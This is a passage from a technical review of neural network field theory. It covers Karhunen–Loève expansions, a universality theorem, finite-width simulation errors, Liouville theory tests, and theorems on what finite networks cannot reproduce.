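One can choose the $f_k$ to be orthonormal. Mercer's theorem then states that $K(t,s) = \sum_k\lambda_k f_k(t)f_k(s)$. Next, project the random path onto each function:

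$$\theta_k = \int_a^b f_k(t)\,x(t)\,dt, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\theta_j\theta_k] = \int_a^b\!\!\int_a^b f_j(t)\,K(t,s)\,f_k(s)\,dt\,ds = \begin{cases}\lambda_k & j=k\\ 0 & j\neq k.\end{cases}$$

The coefficients are therefore uncorrelated. If we rebuild the path from the first $M$ of them, the mean-square error at time $t$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(x(t)-\sum_{k=1}^M\theta_kf_k(t)\Big)^2\right] = K(t,t)-\sum_{k=1}^M\lambda_kf_k(t)^2,$$

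and Mercer's theorem makes it go to zero. So

$$x(t) = \sum_{k=1}^\infty\theta_k f_k(t).$$

This is a network with one hidden layer of fixed units $f_k$ and countably many random output weights $\theta_k$.

Ordinary quantum systems meet the two conditions. If the excited states have energies $E_n$ above the ground state, the two-point function is $\sum_n c_n e^{-E_n|t-s|}$ with non-negative $c_n$. This function is continuous, and it is finite if the position has finite variance.

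For the harmonic oscillator with $K(t,s) = \frac12e^{-|t-s|}$ on the interval from −1 to 1, the $f_k$ are sines and cosines. The first four terms account for 89% of the path's total variance and the first ten for 96%. After that, the share missing from the first $M$ terms falls as roughly $0.4/M$. No other choice of $M$ fixed functions gives a smaller total mean-square error.

The functions $f_k$ depend only on the two-point function, so everything non-Gaussian about the path is in the joint distribution of the $\theta_k$. For a Gaussian path, the coefficients are independent Gaussians. Compare a path that takes only the values $\pm1/\sqrt2$ and switches between them at random times, on average once every two units of time. Physically it describes a quantum system with two levels. It has the same two-point function as the oscillator above, so it has the same $f_k$ and the same variances $\lambda_k$.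 But its excess kurtosis at any time is −2, and its coefficients must depend on one another in just the right way for the infinite sum to equal $\pm1/\sqrt2$ at almost every moment. (This example also contradicts Ferko and Halverson's remark that their condition makes individual paths continuous. The expansion doesn't need that.)

The expansion applies to random paths whether or not they define a quantum theory, so reflection positivity needs a separate argument. Ferko and Halverson give a way to build it in. Divide the parameters into a shared group $\theta^0$, a group $\theta^+$ that affects only positive times and a group $\theta^-$ that affects only negative times. Suppose that, for fixed $\theta^0$, the last two groups are independent and have mirror-image effects. For any quantity $A$ built from the path at positive times, with $\Theta A$ its reflection,

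$$\mathbb{E}\left[\overline{\Theta A}\,A\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta^0}\left[\,\big|\mathbb{E}[A\,|\,\theta^0]\big|^2\,\right] \ge 0.$$

The drawback is that this singles out time zero, so the path's statistics generally change if one shifts the time.

Markov processes avoid this problem, because their past and future are independent given the present at any moment. If the process also looks the same in reverse, its value at time zero can play the role of $\theta^0$. Feeding such a path $x(t)$ through any network $g$ preserves reflection positivity, because any function of $g(x(t))$ at positive times is also a function of $x(t)$ at positive times. Ferko and Halverson apply deep networks to the oscillator's path to define new quantum systems, and compute their energy levels numerically.

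### Fields without values at points

The Karhunen–Loève argument doesn't carry over directly to fields in two or more dimensions, which usually have infinite variance at a point, like the free scalar without a cutoff. A scaling estimate shows why. On a grid of spacing $a$ in $d$ dimensions, the squared-derivative term in the action contributes about

$$a^d\left(\frac{\phi(x+a)-\phi(x)}{a}\right)^2$$

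per grid point. For this to stay of ordinary size as $a$ shrinks, the difference between neighbouring values must scale as $a^{1-d/2}$. In one dimension that is $\sqrt a$, so the path is continuous but very jagged. In two dimensions the difference doesn't shrink at all, and in three it grows as $1/\sqrt a$.

One therefore works with weighted averages $\phi(f) = \int\phi(x)f(x)\,d^dx$, where $f$ is a smooth function that falls off quickly at large distances. A tempered distribution is a rule that assigns a number to every such $f$, linearly and continuously. ("Distribution" here does not refer to probability.) Any ordinary function that doesn't grow too fast defines such a rule through the integral above. The Dirac delta, which assigns $f(0)$ to each $f$, is also a tempered distribution, although no ordinary function produces it. In the mathematical sense, a Euclidean quantum field theory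 is a probability distribution over tempered distributions, and it must satisfy conditions such as reflection positivity.

### The universality theorem

Ferko, Halverson and Mutchler (2026), in *Universality of Neural Network Field Theory*, proved that every probability distribution over tempered distributions has a network description with countably many real parameters. The main step uses the Borel isomorphism theorem. Borel sets are built from simple sets, such as intervals on the line, by taking complements and countable unions. A probability distribution assigns probabilities to these sets. A Borel isomorphism pairs the elements of two spaces one to one, in such a way that Borel sets in either space correspond to Borel sets in the other.

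The theorem guarantees such a pairing between any two uncountable spaces of a broad class called standard Borel spaces. The class includes the space $\mathbb{R}^{\mathbb N}$ of infinite lists of real numbers. It also includes the space of tempered distributions, which follows from known results even though that space has no suitable notion of distance. So there is an isomorphism $\psi$ that converts each field into a list of numbers. The rest of the proof is short:

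1. Draw a field $\phi$ from the given theory.
2. Define its parameters as $\theta = \psi(\phi)$. Since $\phi$ is random, this gives a probability distribution over $\theta$.
3. Use the inverse map $\psi^{-1}$ as the architecture. A draw of $\theta$ then produces $\psi^{-1}(\theta) = \phi$, with the right probabilities.

This argument uses no physics and would work equally well for random photographs. The pairing between parameters and fields also need not be continuous, so a tiny change in a parameter could produce an unrelated field.

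Tempered distributions, however, have an explicit map. The Hermite functions $h_0, h_1, h_2,\dots$ are polynomials multiplied by $e^{-x^2/2}$, and form an orthonormal basis for functions on the line. The numbers $\theta_k = \phi(h_k)$ determine a tempered distribution $\phi$, so $\phi = \sum_k\theta_kh_k$. For the Dirac delta, these numbers are $h_k(0)$, which begin 0.751, 0, −0.531, 0, 0.460. They shrink so slowly that the sum doesn't converge to an ordinary function, but it still gives the correct value, $f(0)$, when applied to any smooth $f$.

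The Hermite basis, which Ferko and colleagues offer for specific cases, covers every tempered distribution on the line, and products of Hermite functions do the same in higher dimensions. A single explicit architecture therefore works for all theories, although Ferko and colleagues call their general proof non-constructive. The theories differ only in the joint distribution of the coefficients, but for an interacting theory, finding this distribution is as hard as constructing the theory itself.

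### One parameter is enough, formally

The number of parameters depends on how one writes the network. One of Ferko and Halverson's examples, $\cos(t+\theta)$ with a uniformly random phase $\theta$, has one parameter, but its Karhunen–Loève expansion over a full period has two coefficients, proportional to $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. Ferko and colleagues show that every theory covered by their theorem can be described with a single parameter, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

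The trick is to use its decimal digits, which are independent and uniformly random. One can deal them out to infinitely many new numbers. For example, let the first number take every second digit, let the second take every second one of those left over, and so on. For the draw 0.3141592653589793, this gives

| New number | Positions of its digits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 0.34525599 |
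| $u_2$ | 2, 6, 10, 14 | 0.1937 |
| $u_3$ | 4, 12 | 0.18 |
| $u_4$ | 8 | 0.6 |
| $u_5$ | 16 | 0.3 |

With infinitely many digits, the $u_k$ are independent and each is uniform between 0 and 1. The first parameter, $\theta_1$, is the value that a draw from its desired distribution falls below with probability $u_1$. For a standard Gaussian, $u_1 = 0.345$ gives $\theta_1 = -0.40$. Then $u_2$ determines $\theta_2$ in the same way from its distribution given $\theta_1$, and so on down the list. The parameters can have any joint distribution, including one with strong dependence.

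The table also shows why this network is impractical. Ordinary computer numbers have about 16 digits, which here are used up by five parameters, with only one digit each for the last two of the five. Ferko and Mutchler point out that the single parameter contains unlimited information in its digits, so evaluating the network exactly generally takes infinitely many operations. The number of parameters therefore can't distinguish a finite network from an infinite one, and their theorems about finite networks restrict the architecture instead.

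### What the theorem establishes

The proof in the universality paper requires non-negative probabilities over fields, although the abstract refers to "any quantum field theory". Ferko and Mutchler state this condition and name fermions and gauge theories with a theta angle as cases that don't meet it. So the theorem doesn't cover the Grassmann networks above, or the conformal networks whose parameter "densities" aren't probabilities. It also doesn't identify which densities give reflection-positive theories.

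The theorem also assumes that the field theory already exists. *Constructive Neural Network Field Theory* therefore calls it a representation theorem, since it supplies an architecture for a given probability distribution. To construct a theory, one must start from an architecture and a density and prove that the resulting distributions converge, as that paper does for $\phi^4$ theory in two dimensions.

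The theorem keeps the broad definition of a network as any random function with parameters, and extends it to random tempered distributions. Harvey notes that an ordinary lattice simulation then counts as a network, with the field values at the grid points as parameters and the rule that assembles them into a field as the architecture. The classical universal approximation theorem is more specific, because it concerns networks that people train, built as sums of a fixed type of unit such as $\sigma(b\cdot x+c)$. The new theorem gives no reason to think that trainable networks are especially suited to field theory.

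Harvey also argues that a representation is useful for computation only if it is finite and one can estimate its errors without already knowing the answer. But Harvey treats defining field theories as a separate aim, which doesn't require evaluating anything.

The theorem helps most with that aim. Halverson defends a minimal definition of field theory that physicists with different requirements can share. Such a definition would be a poor one if it excluded known theories, and the theorem proves that it doesn't exclude any theories of scalar fields with ordinary probabilities. This is a modest result, since a broad enough definition was always likely to include them.

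Ferko and colleagues also argue that explicit bases make the description usable in particular examples. On a sphere, the natural basis is the spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of sines and cosines, and they use it to simulate Liouville theory, an interacting theory in two dimensions. They also observe that many useful architectures, including the free scalar network, aren't one-to-one, meaning that different parameters can produce the same field. Large trained networks have the same redundancy, which seems to help them learn, so they suggest that one might train a network to reproduce a target theory instead of designing its density by hand.

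## 2025 and 2026: errors when a finite network is used to simulate a field

A computer can only sample networks with finitely many units. When the goal is to simulate the infinite-width field theory, the $1/N$ terms that Halverson, Maiti and Stoner read as interactions in 2020 are errors. Sen and Vaidya calculated how large these errors become in $\phi^4$ theory. Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Architecture and Fundamental Bounds in Neural Network Field Theory*, compared networks for the same free field and found that some are far more accurate than others.

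Suppose we estimate a correlator by averaging over $M$ networks of width $N$. As $M$ grows, the estimate converges to the correlator of the width-$N$ ensemble, which generally differs from the target. This difference is the bias, and drawing more networks doesn't reduce it. The noise is the random scatter of the estimate around the width-$N$ correlator. Its variance falls as $1/M$, but making the networks wider eventually stops reducing it.

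### One free field, many networks

The free scalar network of 2021 has uniformly distributed frequencies and amplitudes proportional to $1/\sqrt{b^2+m^2}$, but one can divide the factor $1/(b^2+m^2)$ between the frequency density and the squared amplitude in other ways without changing the spectrum. Zhang's family is

$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N A(b_i)\cos(b_i\cdot x+c_i), \qquad P(b) = \frac{f(b)}{(2\pi)^d\,\Omega_a\,(b^2+m^2)^{a+1}}, \qquad A(b)^2 = 2\,\Omega_a\,(b^2+m^2)^a.$$

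The function $f$ equals 1 at $b=0$ and falls to zero beyond the cutoff $\Lambda$, and $\Omega_a$ is the constant that normalises $P$. It will help to define it as a function of a separation $s$:

$$\Omega_a(s) = \int\frac{d^dk}{(2\pi)^d}\,\frac{f(k)\,e^{ik\cdot s}}{(k^2+m^2)^{a+1}}, \qquad \Omega_a = \Omega_a(0).$$

The exponent $a$ cancels from $P(b)A(b)^2$, so every member of the family has the kernel $K(x,y) = \Omega_0(x-y)$ at every width. The 2021 network matches the $a=-1$ member, except that its output weights are Gaussian. At $a=0$ all units have the same amplitude, and the frequencies follow the free scalar's spectrum. At $a=1$ most frequencies are low, and the rare high ones have large amplitudes.

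The four-point function does depend on $a$. As in any layer of independent units, it is Wick's rule times $1-1/N$ plus the four-point function of a single unit divided by $N$:

$$G^{(4)} = \left(1-\frac1N\right)\left(K_{12}K_{34}+K_{13}K_{24}+K_{14}K_{23}\right) + \frac{\Omega_a}{2N}\left[\Omega_{-a}(s_1)+\Omega_{-a}(s_2)+\Omega_{-a}(s_3)\right],$$

where $s_1 = x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4$, and $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the same for the other two pairings.

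The target decays exponentially as the points move apart, but the single-unit term depends only on the three combinations $s_i$, which can stay small. In one dimension with $a=0$, no cutoff and points at 0, $r$, $2r$ and $3r$, one of the combinations is zero, and the relative bias grows from $2.4/N$ at $mr=1$ to $200/N$ at $mr=3$ and $11{,}000/N$ at $mr=5$. Zhang shows that this exponential growth is general for $a\le0$, although its rate depends on how the points are arranged.

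With $a=-1$ the cutoff increases the error. In two dimensions with $\Lambda=100m$ and a Gaussian cutoff, a combination of length $1/m$ contributes about 1,500 times as much as it does with $a=0$. With $a=1$, $\Omega_{-1}(s)$ is proportional to $e^{-\Lambda^2s^2/2}$, so the single-unit term is negligible unless the four points nearly form a parallelogram, which makes one of the $s_i$ almost zero. If bias were the only concern, $a=1$ would be the best choice for a free field.

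### Why noise favours equal amplitudes

The variance of an estimated $2n$-point function is

$$\frac1M\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x_1)^2\cdots\phi(x_{2n})^2\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x_1)\cdots\phi(x_{2n})\right]^2\right).$$

The first term does not decay with distance, because squares are never negative. If the points are far apart, we can estimate it by averaging over the phases and treating the points separately. For given frequencies, $\phi(x)^2$ then averages to

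$$V = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{A(b_i)^2}{2}$$

at every point, so the variance is roughly $\mathbb{E}[V^{2n}]/M$. The mean of $V$ is $\Omega_0$ whatever $a$ is. By Jensen's inequality, $\mathbb{E}[V^{2n}]$ is therefore at least $\Omega_0^{2n}$, with equality only if $V$ is the same in every draw. That requires equal amplitudes, which means $a=0$. Zhang finds the same minimum by differentiating the leading finite-width terms with respect to $a$. The argument from $V$ also covers divisions of the propagator that aren't powers, and it shows that Gaussian output weights add noise.

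For a four-point function in two dimensions, with $\Lambda=100m$ and $N=100$, this estimate gives a variance about 480 times its $a=0$ value at $a=-1$ and about 2,300 times its $a=0$ value at $a=1$.

Even at $a=0$, or at infinite width, the variance $\Omega_0^{2n}/M$ remains. Leaving out prefactors, the correlator itself is of size $\Omega_0^n e^{-nmr}$ when the points are a distance $r$ apart. The ratio of signal to noise is then $\sqrt M\,e^{-nmr}$, and bringing it up to 1 takes about $e^{2nmr}$ networks:

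| Distance in units of 1/m | Networks for a two-point function | Networks for a four-point function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 55 |
| 3 | 400 | 1.6 × 10⁵ |
| 5 | 2.2 × 10⁴ | 5 × 10⁸ |

Reducing the error to 10% takes a hundred times as many networks. Including the prefactors raises the requirement from 160,000 networks to about 14 million for four points at the corners of a square in two dimensions, with an average distance of $3/m$ and $\Lambda=100m$.

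Lattice simulations have the same problem, which Giorgio Parisi and Peter Lepage analysed in the 1980s. Zhang hopes that lattice physicists' methods for reducing variance will carry over to networks. *A variational framework for variance reduction in lattice field theory* (2026) reports a roughly hundredfold reduction in variance for weakly coupled $\phi^4$ theory, but only a marginal one at the strongest coupling tested. Since the computation needed for a four-point function grows as $e^{4mr}$, even a hundredfold reduction would extend the distance $r$ at which it can be measured by only about $1.2/m$.

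### Extrapolating to infinite width

Simulating several widths and extrapolating to $1/N=0$ can remove the bias, but not the noise. Zhang tested this on the free scalar in two dimensions, with $\Lambda=100m$ and $a$ equal to −1, 0 and 1. The test used 50 random arrangements of four points, each rescaled so that the average distance between points was $0.3/m$, $1/m$ or $3/m$. For each value of $a$, Zhang drew 10⁸ networks at each of the widths 30, 50 and 100, then fitted a straight line in $1/N$ to the ratio of the measured four-point function to Wick's prediction and extrapolated it to $1/N=0$.

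At $a=-1$ the ratios measured at finite width were wrong by orders of magnitude. At $a=1$ they agreed with 1 at every width, but with large error bars. After extrapolation, the uncertainties were much smaller at $a=0$ than at the other two values. The extrapolated ratios were consistent with the correct answer for all 50 arrangements at all three values of $a$. This is strong evidence only at $a=0$, because the estimates at $a=\pm1$ were too noisy to exclude most wrong answers.

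A straight-line fit is correct here because the free four-point function is exactly linear in $1/N$. The six-point function also has a $1/N^2$ term, so it needs a quadratic fit or wider networks. Extrapolation adds noise. If the three widths have equal errors, the extrapolated value's error is 1.4 times that of a single width, despite using three times as many networks. For the square above, this error would be about half of the signal even at $a=0$.

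### Interactions that don't cancel

The experiment concerned a free field, whose correlators we know anyway. For $\phi^4$ theory, the 2023 construction multiplies the parameter density by $e^{-\frac{\lambda}{4!}\int\phi^4}$. To first order in $\lambda$, this changes the two-point function by

$$-\frac{\lambda}{4!}\int d^dx\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x_1)\phi(x_2)\phi(x)^4\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x_1)\phi(x_2)\right]\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x)^4\right]\right),$$

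where the averages are over free networks. In the target theory, the bracket vanishes when $x$ is far from $x_1$ and $x_2$. In a finite cosine network it generally doesn't, because a unit that contributes at $x_1$ and $x_2$ also contributes everywhere else. Sen and Vaidya found that the integral therefore contains terms proportional to the volume of space.

Zhang worked out how these terms depend on $a$. In a volume $\mathcal V$, the leading one is

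$$-\frac{\lambda\,\mathcal V\,\Omega_0}{4N}\Big[\Omega_a\,\Omega_{-a}(x_1-x_2)-\Omega_0\,\Omega_0(x_1-x_2)\Big].$$

It vanishes at $a=0$, which is a second reason to prefer equal amplitudes. At $a=-1$ it can be very large. In two dimensions with $\Lambda=100m$ and an area of $100/m^2$, it changes the field's variance at a point by about $79{,}000/N$ times as much as the true first-order correction does.

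The cancellation at $a=0$ requires exactly constant amplitudes. Gaussian output weights triple the first term in the bracket, so a term proportional to the volume remains for any $a$. Even with constant amplitudes, the first-order correction contains a $1/N$ error that is the same at every separation, so the error still grows exponentially with distance relative to the signal. Zhang checked both conclusions for the four-point function to second order in $\lambda$ but did not simulate the interacting theory.

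### Why renormalisation doesn't absorb the errors

In ordinary $\phi^4$ theory, large cutoff-dependent corrections are harmless because one can absorb them into the mass, the coupling and the normalisation of the field. One chooses these numbers to match a few measured quantities, and then predicts everything else. Sen and Vaidya asked whether this also works for the errors of a finite network. They used the original network, with $a=-1$ and Gaussian output weights, in up to four dimensions.

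Adjusting the mass and the normalisation removes the volume term from the two-point function but leaves a relative error of order $\lambda\,\Lambda^d\xi^4/N$, where $\xi$ is the correlation length, about $1/m$. For a coupling of order 1 in units of the mass, the network must be much wider than $(\Lambda\xi)^d$ to keep this error small. In four dimensions, even a modest cutoff of ten times the mass requires many more than 10,000 units.

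Other leftovers come from simple counting. In the target theory, the basic loop correction to the mass appears once at order $\lambda$, twice at order $\lambda^2$ and so on. These contributions form a geometric series, which is why a single change of mass can absorb them all. In a network, the terms that imitate Wick's rule must use a different unit for each pairing. With $n$ pairings this gives a factor

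$$\left(1-\frac1N\right)\left(1-\frac2N\right)\cdots\left(1-\frac{n-1}{N}\right) \approx 1-\frac{n(n-1)}{2N}.$$

One loop involves three pairings and two loops involve five, so the factors are $1-3/N$ and $1-10/N$. In a geometric series, the second factor would be the square of the first, about $1-6/N$. The difference is $-4/N$ times the square of a loop correction that grows with the cutoff, and no choice of mass removes this difference. Sen and Vaidya expect errors of order $(\lambda\Lambda^{d-2}\xi^{d-2})^n/N$ at order $\lambda^n$ when $d>2$, though their explicit calculations stop at one loop.

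Their remedy is to change the interaction. Write $\phi=\sum_k\phi_k$, where $\phi_k$ is the contribution of unit $k$, and keep only the terms of $\phi^4$ in which all four units are different. With $S_r = \sum_k\phi_k^r$, the sum of these terms is

$$S_1^4-6S_1^2S_2+3S_2^2+8S_1S_3-6S_4.$$

Computing the four sums at each point takes time proportional to $N$, so the new interaction does not take much more computation than $\phi^4$. It leaves the two-point function unchanged at first order in $\lambda$. As the network widens, $S_2$ approaches the variance $C$ of the field, while $S_3$ and $S_4$ vanish. The expression then becomes the Wick-ordered interaction $\phi^4-6C\phi^2+3C^2$, so the remedy amounts to a version of Wick ordering adapted to finite width.

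Cutoff-dependent errors return at higher orders and in the six-point function. Sen and Vaidya conclude that the $1/N$ corrections are not renormalisable with either interaction. They add that this failure of perturbation theory doesn't rule out a non-perturbative definition of the theory.

All these errors vanish if $N\to\infty$ at a fixed cutoff, but the width must grow as the cutoff rises. *Constructive Neural Network Field Theory* gives a sufficient growth rate for two dimensions and a finite volume. It divides the frequencies into bands, each reaching twice as high as the one before, and gives each band its own units. It draws the frequencies and phases only once and averages over the output weights alone. The correlators then converge if the number of units in a band grows slightly faster than the fourth power of its frequency, so a band at a hundred times the lowest frequency needs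 more than 10⁸ times as many units as the lowest band. A slower rate might also work, but the constants in the proof grow with the volume.

### Liouville theory on a sphere

Ferko and colleagues tested a network on Liouville theory, an interacting two-dimensional theory whose three-point function is known exactly. The theory has the interaction $\mu e^{2\beta\phi}$ and is used in string theory and in models of two-dimensional gravity. Its basic observables are products of operators $e^{2q\phi}$ at different points, where $q$ is called the charge. Physicists proposed the formula for the three-point function in the 1990s, and mathematicians have since proved it. It is called the DOZZ formula after its four discoverers.

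The network writes the field on a sphere as a constant plus a sum of spherical harmonics:

$$\phi = c+X, \qquad X = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{m=-\ell}^{\ell}\theta_{\ell m}Y_{\ell m}.$$

With $L=30$ there are 960 harmonics, whose coefficients are independent Gaussians with variance $2\pi/(\ell(\ell+1))$. The paper gives $4\pi$ instead of $2\pi$, which is twice what its action implies. Because the harmonics are fixed functions, $X$ is exactly Gaussian for any $L$, so it has none of the $1/N$ bias of a cosine network. The main systematic errors come from leaving out the finer harmonics and from evaluating the interaction on a grid.

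The interaction enters through the constant $c$. For each draw of $X$, the simulation computes

$$M_X = \mu\int :e^{2\beta X}:$$

by summing over a grid of 100 by 200 points. The colons mean that the exponential is divided by its average over free fields. The simulation then draws $t=e^{2\beta c}$ from an exponential distribution with mean $1/M_X$, and averages the product of the three operators $:e^{2qX}:$ times $t^{s-1}/M_X$. Here $s=(q_1+q_2+q_3-Q)/\beta$ and $Q=\beta+1/\beta$.

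Plain sampling of the coefficients would be very noisy. For one operator in the free field, the mean square divided by the squared mean is $e^{4q^2\mathrm{Var}(X)}$, and $\mathrm{Var}(X)$ is 3.5 at $L=30$. The theory requires the three charges to add up to more than $Q$, which is at least 2, so at least one charge exceeds 2/3. At $q=2/3$ the ratio is already about 510, because rare draws with very large values dominate the average. Ferko and colleagues therefore used importance sampling. A warm-up phase finds the draws that contribute most and adjusts the sampling distribution to produce more of them, and a second phase takes the measurements.

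They ran 10 experiments of 50,000 draws each and varied one charge while holding the other two fixed. The results agreed with the exact formula to within a few percent after they fitted one overall constant for each choice of $\mu$ and $\beta$. They attribute the constant to the cutoff, which changes the effective value of $\mu$. This can't be the whole explanation. The exact formula contains the factor $\mu^{-s}$, so a change in $\mu$ would multiply the result by a factor that depends on the charges, not by a constant.

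The agreement was worse in a second set of runs, where several exact values fell outside the error bars. Some of these runs had charges close to the Seiberg bound, $Q/2$, where the exact three-point function generally vanishes.

Harvey objects that the exact answer was needed to establish the simulation's accuracy. The results match the known formula only up to a fitted constant, and the evidence that the importance sampling worked is that it reproduced that formula. An unsolved theory would have no such formula for fitting the constant or testing the sampling, and the runs near the Seiberg bound show that error bars alone can mislead. Refining the simulation also makes sampling harder, because the variance of a single operator grows as $L^{4q^2}$. At $q=2/3$, using ten times as many values of $\ell$ would increase the variance nearly sixtyfold. Harvey notes that lattice simulations of such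 operators also have this problem, but that the lattice's local structure offers ways to reduce the variance.

The objection is fair. Testing a new method on a solved theory is sensible, but it can't replace studying how the result changes with $L$, the grid and the sampling, which Ferko and colleagues did not do in detail. They do report a useful check, in which a known shift of the field removes the three operators from the average and leaves only a power of $M_X$ to estimate. This gave a comparable match with less computing. They preferred the direct method because it averages the original operators over random networks, but the shift would be easier to trust for an unsolved theory.

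Researchers have used similar truncated networks to simulate vortices, theories with Virasoro symmetry and the free electromagnetic field. Ferko and Mutchler caution that there is no general guarantee about the statistical errors of such truncations.

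## August to November 2026: what finite networks cannot reproduce

Zhang, and separately Sen and Vaidya, calculated how far particular finite networks are from their target fields, but did not settle whether a better-designed finite network could match a quantum field exactly. Two papers from August 2026, one by Harvey and one by Ferko and Mutchler, proved that large classes of finite networks cannot. In two or more dimensions, the two-point function alone is usually enough to show this.

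### Why the two-point function must be constant

Let $\phi$ be a random function of $d\ge2$ variables with finite variance at every point. Harvey proved that its two-point function $K$ must be constant if $K$ is continuous, is invariant under translations, rotations and reflections, and satisfies the two-point part of reflection positivity. The average of $(\phi(x)-\phi(y))^2$ is then zero for any two points $x$ and $y$, so the field never varies from place to place.

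The proof follows the correlator as two points move apart in imaginary time. Since $K$ is continuous and translation-invariant, it is a mixture of waves,

$$K(x) = \int e^{ip\cdot x}\,d\nu(p),$$

where $\nu$ is a non-negative measure on momenta with total mass $K(0)$. Split $p$ into a component $p_0$ along the time direction and a spatial part $\mathbf p$. Instead of the field at a single point, use its average over space, weighted by a smooth bump. Two such averages a time $t$ apart have the correlator

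$$k(t) = \int\cos(p_0t)\,w(\mathbf p)\,d\nu(p),$$

with a weight $w\ge0$ that falls off quickly for large $\mathbf p$.

Reflection positivity makes $k$ convex. Give the average at time $t_1$ the coefficient 1 and the average at time $t_2$ the coefficient −1. The condition then becomes

$$k(2t_1)-2k(t_1+t_2)+k(2t_2)\ge0,$$

so the value of $k$ halfway between two times is never above the mean of its values at those times.

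Rotation invariance makes the slope of $k$ zero at $t=0$. The derivative is $-\int p_0\sin(p_0t)\,w\,d\nu$, which vanishes at $t=0$ as long as $\int|p_0|\,w\,d\nu$ is finite. Among momenta of length $r$, the weight $w$ suppresses those with a large spatial part and leaves two small caps around $p_0=\pm r$. The caps take up a fraction of the sphere proportional to $r^{-(d-1)}$, and $|p_0|$ is about $r$ there, so their contribution scales as $r^{2-d}$. This is bounded for $d\ge2$, and $\nu$ has finite total mass because the variance is finite, so the integral is finite. In one dimension there is no spatial part to suppress, and the contribution grows like $r$.

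The function $k$ starts with slope zero, and the slope of a convex function never decreases, so $k$ can't fall. It also can't rise above $k(0)$, because a covariance can't exceed the variance. Hence $k$ is constant, which requires every momentum in $\nu$ to have $p_0=0$. The same argument works for any choice of time direction, so every momentum in $\nu$ is perpendicular to all directions and must be zero.

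A kernel with a cusp shows why the proof averages over space. Cosine units of constant amplitude whose frequencies follow a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution have the kernel $e^{-|x|}$. On a single line perpendicular to the mirror, this is the kernel of a harmonic oscillator, and it passes every two-point test. It violates positivity when each point is replaced by a long row of points parallel to the mirror. Per unit length, the correlator of two rows a distance $t$ apart is $\int e^{-\sqrt{t^2+y^2}}\,dy$, which is 1.204, 0.559 and 0.241 at $t=1$, 2 and 3. Positivity requires the product of the outer two values to be at least the square of the middle one, but the product is 0.290 and the square is 0.313.

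The theorem does not apply to the free scalar because the field's variance at a point is infinite. For a given spatial momentum, its correlator is $e^{-\mu t}/2\mu$, where $\mu$ is the particle's energy. The slope at $t=0$ is −½, so the correlator can fall from the start.

The proof doesn't use the width, the depth or the higher correlators, so the result holds for any dependence between units. It also applies to infinite-width limits with finite variance, such as the free scalar network with its cutoff in place.

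### The divergence at coincident points

Ferko and Mutchler arrive at the same conflict from the quantum side. Euclidean invariance and reflection positivity force the connected two-point function to be a mixture of free-scalar propagators with different masses:

$$\tilde K(p) = \int_0^\infty\frac{\rho(d\mu^2)}{p^2+\mu^2}, \qquad \rho\ge0.$$

Physicists call this the Källén–Lehmann representation. It implies that if the field is averaged over a region of size $\epsilon$, which suppresses momenta above about $1/\epsilon$, the variance of the average grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks. The growth is at least as fast as $\log(1/\epsilon)$ in two dimensions and $\epsilon^{2-d}$ in $d>2$ dimensions. For the free scalar in two dimensions, each tenfold reduction in $\epsilon$ adds about 0.37 to the variance.

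A network whose variance is at most $V$ near the point can't reproduce this growth, because the variance of an average is also at most $V$. This rules out networks with bounded activations and finite-variance output weights, as well as ReLU networks with Gaussian parameters. The argument works for any fixed depth, even if the units depend on one another.

Finite variance is a condition on the ensemble, however, and even a single unit can violate it. Draw a frequency $W$ from any positive density $q$ with $q(W)=q(-W)$, draw a uniform phase $c$, and let

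$$\phi(x) = \sqrt{\frac{2\tilde K(W)}{(2\pi)^d\,q(W)}}\;\cos(W\cdot x+c).$$

Every draw is a cosine of finite size, but averaging over $W$ gives exactly the target's two-point function, including its divergence at coincident points. Zhang's $a=1$ network with its cutoff removed is an example in two dimensions.

A single random cosine can have the exact two-point function of a massive field in four dimensions. But Ferko and Mutchler proved that in two or more dimensions, no network with one hidden layer of finite width can reproduce all the correlators of a non-trivial scalar field that satisfies the Osterwalder–Schrader axioms. The result holds for any joint distribution of the parameters, with or without finite variance.

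This proof depends on a strong form of cluster decomposition, in which any two observables are independent when they are far apart. Translating the field only multiplies each wave by a phase, so it doesn't change whether a draw of the field contains no momenta in some region. That event is therefore the same as its translated copy, yet must also be independent of it, so its probability $P$ satisfies $P=P^2$ and is 0 or 1. It can't be 1, because the Källén–Lehmann formula gives a positive variance in every region of momentum space. So a typical draw of the quantum field contains momenta in every region.

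A draw of the network does not. Each unit depends on $x$ only through $b_i\cdot x$, so its momenta all lie on the line through the origin in the direction of $b_i$, and the whole network covers at most $N$ lines. Choose $N+1$ momentum regions such that no line through the origin meets more than one of them, and let $\phi_k$ be a measurement of the field that responds only to region $k$. In every draw of the network, at least one of these measurements is zero, so

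$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi_1^2\,\phi_2^2\cdots\phi_{N+1}^2\right] = 0.$$

For the quantum field, one can choose the measurements so that this average is positive.

The two theories therefore disagree in some $(2N+2)$-point function. For a single cosine, this is a four-point function. At width 100 it is a 202-point function, which nobody could measure, but the theorem doesn't imply that the lower correlators agree. For the cosine networks, the four-point functions disagree at every finite width. The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, and Ferko and Mutchler conjecture a similar result for deep networks.

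### One dimension: fixed units

In one dimension the variance at a point is finite, so neither short-distance argument applies. Start with a network whose units are fixed functions,

$$x(t) = x_0(t)+\sum_{k=1}^N\theta_kf_k(t),$$

where only the $\theta_k$ are random. They may have any joint distribution.

Ferko and Mutchler rule this out by counting dimensions. The $N$ functions $f_k$ span a finite-dimensional space, so there is a nonzero function $h$ orthogonal to all of them. For the network, the quantity $\int h(t)\,x(t)\,dt$ then has the same value in every draw. For a quantum system, its variance is

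$$\int\rho(dm)\int\frac{d\omega}{2\pi}\,\frac{2m}{\omega^2+m^2}\,|\tilde h(\omega)|^2,$$

which is positive for every nonzero $h$.

For example, if a network has a single constant unit on the interval from −1 to 1 and $h(t)=t$, the integral of $h(t)$ times the network's output is always zero. For the oscillator with two-point function $\frac12e^{-|t-s|}$, the same integral has variance $\frac23-4e^{-2}$, or about 0.125.

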